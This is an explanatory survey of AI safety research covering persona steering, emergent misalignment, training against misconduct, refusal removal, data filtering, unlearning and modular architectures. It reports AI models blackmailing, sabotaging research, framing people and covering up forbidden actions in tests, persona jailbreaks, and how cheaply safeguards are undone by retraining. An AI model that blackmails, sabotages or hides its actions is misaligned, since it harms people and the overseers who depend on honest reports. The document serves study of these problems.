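Suppose a model's stream has only two numbers, and $v$ = (1, 0). Reckless advice has weights (0.8, 0.6), flawed code has (0.6, 0.8), and arithmetic has (0, 1). Adding 2$v$ to the stream raises reckless advice by 1.6 and flawed code by 1.2, and leaves arithmetic unchanged. This strengthens both bad habits, even if the weights that carry them out are in different parts of the model. A trait can therefore be spread across the weights and behaviour but be easy to adjust at one point in between. Real layers are more complicated, and strong steering made GPT-4o incoherent, so the researchers limited its strength.

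Bad character in GPT-4o involved more than one trait, however. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, and different features led to different misconduct. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while a satire feature did produce them. The training sets also activated different mixtures of features, and the mixture from insecure code was the most unusual.

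### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Researchers can also look for a chosen trait directly, using the "persona vectors" that Chen and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain description of a trait. It then finds a direction for the trait by comparing replies that show it with replies that don't, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. A developer can monitor this direction to see whether the trait is getting stronger, or subtract it to weaken the trait without retraining.

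Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to a model's whole default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The roles' activations differed mainly in how much they resembled those of the model's usual assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles.

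Steering the models away from the assistant end made them take on other identities. Qwen normally identified itself as a language model even when the prompt cast it as an economist, but after steering it gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Steering the models further often made their responses mystical or theatrical.

The axis also affects safety. Jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests produced harmful replies in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant end reduced the harmful replies considerably. The steered models usually gave harmless answers rather than refusing. When a user asked one playing an eco-extremist how to disrupt a polluting business, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism.

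Models can also drift along the axis without a jailbreak attempt. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks, but moved away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models about their own nature. Harmful replies were more likely farther from the assistant, though the correlation was moderate. The role mattered too. Models playing a demon were more harmful than models playing an angel, although both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

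To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum amount of activation along the axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the minimum, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

If the minimum is 3, an activation that measures 1 along the axis is raised to 3, and one that measures 5 stays the same. Applying such a minimum to several adjacent layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on such tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

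Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. Part of that character comes from pretraining. When they steered pretrained versions of two models along the axis, the models wrote more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants. The axis doesn't fully describe character, since it took between 4 and 19 dimensions to account for 70% of the variation among the roles.

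### Does a character have a location?

Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads that pushed their three misaligned Qwen models towards misconduct. They ranked 368 heads in each and took the top five. Three heads appeared on all three lists. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training set | Misaligned replies, no heads replaced | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
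|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies remained coherent. A few heads therefore accounted for much of the change in two of the models and less than half in the third, although training had altered weights throughout the model. The test used only nine prompts, and all three models were trained from the same small model, so the shared heads could be specific to that model.

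A misalignment direction found in one model doesn't always carry over to a model trained on different data. Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shared nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this in Olmo for medical and financial advice, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When they deleted the medical model's own direction, its misaligned replies fell from 4.48% to 1.30%, but when they instead deleted the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misaligned replies rose to 15.28%.

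This is hard to reconcile with a universal switch for bad character and fits better with Wang and colleagues' finding that each training set activated its own mixture of features in GPT-4o. A direction computed from one misaligned model would combine the features in that model's proportions, which could be wrong for another model.

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, and misaligned replies fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice brought them down to 0.5%. Training on this unrelated subject mostly repaired the model's general character, but left it more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did.

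### Teaching a model the reasons

If a little bad training can spoil a model's character, a little good training might improve it just as widely. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that this depends on what the training contains. At Anthropic, they tested models in three fictional scenarios where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did so.

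The researchers think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as this explanation would predict.

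They tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three traps:

| Extra training | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar traps, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar traps, model also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
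| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks it through, so they look much less like the test. Yet they worked as well as about 28 times as much training on traps that resemble the test. The quality of the examples was crucial, as misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

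The two kinds of training differed more in a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar traps, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test can make misconduct harder to notice, because it removes the behavior that would reveal the problem but leaves most of the problem in place.

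The principles come from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave. The version published in January 2026 gives the reasons behind its principles, while the previous version mostly listed them. Anthropic also trains on it. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably, and trained models on them before teaching them to chat. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

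A model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it. The researchers found that models with better knowledge of the constitution also tended to blackmail less often. But the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. Even after this training, the models were not fully tied to the character in the documents. Lu and colleagues found something similar in open models.

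Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide further evidence that examples of good behaviour alone don't determine a model's values. They trained models on documents about a set of principles, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from the same fine-tuning examples.

The odds example suggests why bad examples may spread more easily than good ones. A helpful assistant rarely writes flawed code without being asked, so each flawed answer is strong evidence of a different character. But many characters would decline to blackmail someone in a given story, including one that never noticed the opportunity, so good behaviour alone is weak evidence of which character the model should adopt. Adding the reasons for the behaviour leaves fewer characters that fit. This explanation is consistent with the results,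 but nobody has tested it directly, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

The results in *Teaching Claude Why* are limited because the three traps are fictional, the experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the company was assessing its own product. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that good training can carry over to situations far from those in training, but a good score on a few traps is weak evidence that it has done so everywhere.

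### What removing refusals would leave

The closest evidence on character without refusals comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave the same 44 questions to a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse. It scored 7% for misalignment, all from a few narrow areas, and showed no general malice. In one of those areas, it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the normal version. So refusal training did not give GPT-4o its generally decent character and did little to protect that character from fine-tuning.

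Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When the researchers rewarded bad answers, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal version. Removing refusals might therefore leave a model's character intact at first but make that character easier to corrupt with later training.

Deleting refusal from a finished model also seems to leave its moral knowledge in place. After Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal from models in three families, simple detectors could still identify moral distinctions in the activations with perfect accuracy. This fits OLMo-3's nearly unchanged score on moral judgements. Removing refusal may make models less honest, though, since those altered by Arditi and colleagues endorsed popular falsehoods more often.

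None of these experiments removed the refusals from a finished model and then measured how it behaves in the traps, in long conversations with vulnerable users, or when working for hours with tools. A test of moral judgement can't replace those measurements. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model noted in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, then chose it anyway.

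## Controlled pretraining: models that never learned the material

Refusal training and character training are applied to a model that has already learned the material in its pretraining text. Data filtering removes material from that text before training, so the finished model lacks the knowledge and doesn't depend on a refusal that someone could delete. How much protection this gives depends mostly on how hard it would be to teach the model the missing material.

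### The "Deep Ignorance" filter

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They tried to produce models that had learned ordinary biology but not the biology of weapons. As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material, they used published papers on neighbouring topics that experts had assembled for WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge.

The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model went through about 15,000 of the papers and listed 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total, went straight into the training data.

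In the second stage, a small classifier estimated whether each document the word list had flagged contained the target material. This corrects many of the list's mistakes, since a news report can mention two of the terms without including any harmful detail. On a mixed test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% as much computation as training a model.

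The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, covering the last 50 billion tokens, included more specialised and instructional text. For one filtered model, they used only the word list, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. For another, they also used the classifier in the final stage, which nearly halved the number of documents removed there. They filled the gaps with repeated or replacement documents to keep the amount of training equal.

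### What the filtered models knew

A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without having learned the material. On the original WMDP biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

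| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, harder version | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version, but on multiple choice they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one test, predicting the final word of a passage, and may just be variation between training runs.

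To save computing time, the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so it hadn't learned much of the material. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning the material, but it provides less evidence about a model that would otherwise have reached expert level.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it measures the fall against the model's lead over guessing:

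$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

This is a fair way to score a four-choice test, but the filtered model gave only about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. It showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, prose or code. The researchers did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

### Unlearning and training against tampering

If a model has already learned the dangerous material, its developer can try to suppress that knowledge through unlearning. The developer can also use tamper-resistant training, which aims to make the finished model hard to retrain, often by exposing it to simulated attacks.

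Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then asked about other supposedly lost facts that couldn't be guessed from the first set. If the information had been removed, the models should still have failed on these other facts, but they recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The unlearning had mostly hidden the facts, much as refusal training can suppress an old ability without removing it.

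Tamper-resistant training has not done much better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review, reports that hostile retraining has consistently undone even the best methods within dozens of small updates to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. They trained both sets of models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles alone made circuit breaking ineffective but did not raise the filtered models' scores on tests of hazardous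 knowledge.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on whether developers remove individual words or whole documents from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Among their largest models, the one trained without the medical words needed 13 times as much text as an unlearned model, while the one trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

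Such comparisons are rough because studies use different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack. Tampering tests can also be informative about closed models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that a model's weakness to some tampering attacks correlates with its weakness to new kinds of hostile prompt, which an ordinary user could send.

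### Material supplied in the prompt

The main limit of data filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract along with the question. The filtered models did well. A model that can search the web could find the missing information itself.

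Circuit breaking helped here because it made models worse at using such material even when they were given the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. But no combination withstood attacks that both retrained the model and supplied it with the material.

How much this weakness matters depends on the material. If anyone can find it with a search engine, a model that repeats it adds little. A model adds more by explaining a difficult paper or combining several, but the open-book test measured only whether it could find an answer in a short passage. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness, by giving vetted biologists a database of sensitive papers and letting everyone else use the same model without the database.

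### What resistance to 10,000 steps is worth

Ten thousand training steps cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100. They also tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The retraining cost more for larger models, reaching about $80 for the largest, which has 3 billion weights.

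Both estimates assume the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data may be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Material for an actual weapon should be harder to collect than this harmless stand-in. The argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data would have to be. The difficulty of getting data also offers less protection against a government or a well-funded group than against an individual.

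A more basic objection is that counting steps may not measure ignorance at all. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing how the unfiltered model's weights express the same computation (its parameterisation) can easily reproduce the apparent resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

A model with one weight shows how this is possible. Suppose its output depends on $w$, and someone rewrites $w$ as $cv$, where $c$ is a fixed number and training can change only $v$. If $g$ is the slope of the error with respect to $w$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one step changes $w$ by

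$$\Delta w = c\,\Delta v = -\eta\,c^2 g$$

With $c$ = 0.1, the model gives exactly the same answers as before but learns 100 times more slowly. It would look highly resistant to retraining even though none of its knowledge had been removed.

This weakens the case that filtering makes knowledge hard to restore, but not the finding that the filtered models knew less before anyone attacked them. Deeb and Roger's method would be a better test than counting training steps. If a filtered model learns half of the missing facts and still doesn't know the other half, it never had them.

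### Mislabelled text and dual-use knowledge

Filtering takes little compute, but correcting its mistakes can take much more. A developer who finds that the filter missed some material, or removed too much, may have to repeat part of the pretraining.

Small leaks can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, which trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases within them. They therefore filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, which removes a medical sentence from a news article and keeps the rest. They express the effect as a slowdown:

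$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. The models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences.

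The labels behind these results had an error rate of about 11%. When Rathi and Radford added more errors on purpose, the filter quickly became less effective. They could compensate by removing text more aggressively, but this made the models worse at everything else.

It is also hard to predict which filter will work. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests, the most accurate classifier was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. This is probably because the preliminary tests used artificial documents, which differed from real training data.

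Some knowledge has both good and bad uses, so even with a perfect classifier, developers would still have to decide what to do with it. Much of what helps someone design a vaccine also helps someone misuse a virus. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. It could make the complete model by teaching the filtered one the missing material, or by keeping that knowledge in a removable part of a single model.

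After the same refusal training, models with token filtering refused health questions about twice as often as unfiltered ones, without refusing ordinary questions more often. This contradicts, at least in medicine, the worry that a model that has never seen dangerous material might not recognise it well enough to refuse. The filtered models may have learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. They were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have them refuse one and discuss the other. Models with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

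### Can a model work out what it never learned?

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes the larger hope behind this research, which is to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. Thinking Machines has a practical interest in this because it develops the open-weight Inkling models. A company that could separate the two could publish a highly capable model without publishing its most dangerous skills.

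The post states a position and doesn't report an experiment on separation. It limits the idea to capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, calls it an open research question, and raises two objections. A capable model might rederive the missing knowledge by general reasoning, and the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too blurry for the two to be separated.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling before release, including by fine-tuning it to bring out its worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But a model can pass this comparison because it is no more capable than those models, so the result isn't evidence that anyone has separated dangerous capabilities from general ability.

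The protein experiments offer some evidence on whether models can rederive what was filtered out of their training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. The filtered models gained about 36% as much, and they must have done so by applying what they had learned from other proteins.

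Filtered models regained some of the missing ability through general learning, but the gap between them and unfiltered models still widened with size. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective in larger models. These results are encouraging, but neither study went beyond 3 billion weights or tested a model that can reason at length about a problem. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn from the few examples that slip through the filter. Rederivation also seems a greater threat in some subjects than in others. Laboratory results are hard to deduce, but a good programmer can often work out how a program might fail.

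### Why filtering suits facts better than conduct

Filtering biology papers out of a model's training data does not improve its honesty or judgement, so it can still flatter users, hide mistakes or give reckless advice. Removing examples of bad conduct may not help either. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that a model can learn only from a small number of documents. A tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge, and a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

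Other researchers have therefore tried adding text instead of removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so many accounts of AIs behaving badly. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the text about AI, and gave them thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option. The added text, about 1% of the training data, consisted of artificial articles, stories and lectures based on some of the scenarios.

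| Change to the pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added text | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and the difference lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. Adding the examples lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only near the end of pretraining worked nearly as well, so a developer could try this on an existing model. The examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

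Choosing between two written options is very different from real conduct, and later tests were less favourable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents to train a larger model, about the size of o4-mini, and then trained it to reason. The documents about good AIs still helped a little on similar multiple-choice questions. In realistic conversations, models trained on documents about good AIs and models trained on documents about bad ones behaved about equally well, and usually at least as well as a model trained on neither. All three had about the same average scores in tests where they acted as agents.

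OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its result doesn't rule out a benefit from combining the documents with safety training. OpenAI also used only fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had better results with stories about admirable AIs and documents that explained Claude's principles.

But explaining principles can be fragile too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for imaginary trade routes. They trained one model, with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this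 to 13%.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In a separate test, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

Baines and colleagues found that the model that had switched to profit and the one that followed the charter had about the same knowledge of the rules. The two models were also about equally likely to state a preference for following the rules over making money. A developer who only asked the models about their principles would not have noticed that one had stopped acting on them.

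## Architectural experiments: putting a capability where it can be removed

Filtering the training data produces one model, trained without the dangerous material. A developer who also wants a version trained on that material, perhaps for vaccine researchers, has to train a second model. Several groups have tried to get both versions from one training run. They decide in advance which weights will hold the dangerous knowledge, then delete those weights from the copies meant for everyone else. Ordinary training doesn't confine knowledge to chosen weights, because every document can change almost every weight.

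### Gradient routing

An ordinary training step changes each weight according to its gradient, the slope of the prediction error with respect to that weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a mask that depends on the text. In simplified form, the change to weight $i$ is

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $m_i(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ may change the weight and 0 if it may not. The whole model still takes part in the prediction, and the mask restricts only what changes afterwards.

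To make knowledge removable, the researchers added spare neurons to some layers of an untrained model. When the model trained on chosen words from the target texts, they limited learning in the original neurons of those layers, so most of the learning went into the spare ones. Then they deleted the spare neurons and briefly trained the model on other text to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried this on a model with 28 million weights that wrote children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to write about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of the training stories on those subjects, deletion removed more of the ability than data filtering did, but it also made the model worse at writing other stories.

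The repair step matters because deleting the neurons also damages unrelated abilities. In a model with 700 million weights, researchers routed 20 biology words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. After a short repair and some retraining on two biology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on general text. The biology gap was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 words out of the calculation, so related knowledge had gone into the same neurons.

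Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too.

### Two blocks and three kinds of text

Selective gradient masking is a stricter version of this method, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It divides the weights into a large shared block and a small reserved block, and handles three kinds of text differently:

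| Training text | Blocks used to predict it | Blocks that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Both | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | Shared only | Shared only |
| Unlabelled | Both | Both |

An invented example shows where the knowledge ends up. Let $s$ and $r$ be the amounts of a subject that the shared and reserved blocks have learned, with 1 as complete knowledge. Suppose each document changes every block that is allowed to learn by half of what is still missing:

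$$\Delta = \tfrac12\,(1 - s - r)$$

Three labelled dangerous documents raise $r$ to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while $s$ stays at zero. The labelling misses the next dangerous document, so both blocks learn from it. Only 0.125 is left to learn, and each block gains 0.0625. Deleting the reserved block then removes 0.9375 of the dangerous knowledge and leaves 0.0625.

Harmless knowledge, by contrast, ends up mostly outside the reserved block. Three labelled harmless documents raise $s$ to 0.875, because the reserved block is switched off and can't contribute. One unlabelled harmless document then adds 0.0625 to each block, so deleting the reserved block removes about 6% of this knowledge.

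Data filtering, applied to a model with only the shared block, discards the three labelled dangerous documents. The model still learns 0.5 from the missed one, eight times as much as the masked model keeps. The masked model keeps less because it trained on the labelled documents first, which left little to learn from the missed one. If the missed document had come first, the shared block would have learned 0.5 from it under either method.

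### How masking compares with filtering

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. The reserved block was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

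They expressed the losses as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have reached the same prediction error with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking, reserved block deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it left the model weaker in every other subject than the narrow filter did. Masking is therefore most useful when labels are poor and missed documents are dangerous.

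Restoring the removed knowledge was about as hard after masking as after filtering. The researchers retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. The masked model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as the model trained with the stricter filter. The model trained with the narrow filter needed 325 steps, and a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning needed only 50.

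### Different modules for different users

A developer may want to control access to several subjects separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and an uncommon programming language that stood in for sensitive code. Each subject had its own small module in every layer. Each subject's modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations. The modules also worked together when all four subjects were on, a combination never used in training.

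The researchers scored each version by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a subject equally well. In a small test on children's stories, a model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on a topic whose module was off. The second score is close to the 0.65 of a model that had never trained on that topic. It is well above zero because a model can predict much of any story from general language skill.

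When half the training text in the larger experiment had no labels, the average score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, the two methods performed about equally well, and so did a simpler one that trains a filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject. However, these sets interfered with one another when several were on.

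The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion weights. Removing a module left larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A large enough model with its virology module off might therefore be better at virology than a small one with the module on.

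Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divided knowledge much more finely. In a model with 1 billion weights, they gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons per layer, drawn from a pool of 8,000. Every article also used a shared set of 500 neurons. Switching off an article's combination removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained.

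That is ideal for a copyright complaint about one article. It suits dangerous knowledge less well, because such knowledge may be spread over many documents, unless the developer groups them all as one source before training. The researchers tested a larger grouping with the Harry Potter books. After they switched off the books' neurons, the model relearned the knowledge no faster than a model that had never trained on the books learned it.

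### Moving knowledge in a finished model

The methods so far require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started from finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. They added eight experts to every layer, trained the new experts on hazardous text and the old ones on general text, and trained the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts.

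One of their models, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, scored 80.8% on WMDP's hazardous biology questions with the new experts and 32.4%, not far above chance, without them. Removing the experts lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge only from 80.1% to 77.2%. The two versions were otherwise identical, so this is strong evidence that the added experts controlled most of the ability.

Deleting the experts was only the first step, though. In another model, Intern-S2, deletion alone lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Applying a conventional unlearning method to the remaining weights then lowered it to 29.6%. Much of the capability that remained after deletion was therefore in the shared part of the model, where later training might restore it.

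Jin and colleagues tested the effect of later training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. The Qwen model's biology score rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best rival unlearning method, and Intern-S2's rose to 55.0%. But they trained the full versions and deleted the experts afterwards, which also removed anything hazardous the experts had learned. This shows that a developer can update a model and still produce a reduced version. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when someone downloads the reduced version and retrains it.

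*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory in Shanghai, describes a 35-billion-weight model built this way, with one set of removable experts for both biology and cybersecurity. *FlexOlmo* (2025) reports modular models of up to 37 billion weights with experts that users can include or leave out, but this option is meant to respect data owners' permissions, not to remove hazards.

### A switch for ability, not willingness

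These modules are closer to a switch than anything researchers have found in an ordinary model. The developer knows where each module is, having put it there. Removing one takes away most of an ability, which returns when the module is restored.

Deleting a virology module makes a model less able to help with virology but doesn't change how readily it refuses, whereas deleting the refusal direction stops it from refusing to use knowledge it already has. A version with every module on could still refuse a virologist's legitimate question, so the developer would have to adjust its refusals separately.

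In principle, routing could also separate kinds of behavior. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to reach either of two squares on a five-by-five grid, with a separate module for each goal. They could direct the agent to the square they wanted by using only one module, even when they could check which square it reached in only a small share of the training. Honesty or caution would be much harder to separate, because no obvious set of texts or actions contains all of it and nothing else.

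### Keeping both versions, or receiving one

A developer who keeps both versions can give a vetted laboratory the model with the virology module and give everyone else the model without it. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos releases, by contrast, share the same weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. An outsider who got past the safeguards on a version without the module would reach a model with weaker knowledge of virology. The developer still has to protect the full weights from theft and decide whom to trust with the full version.

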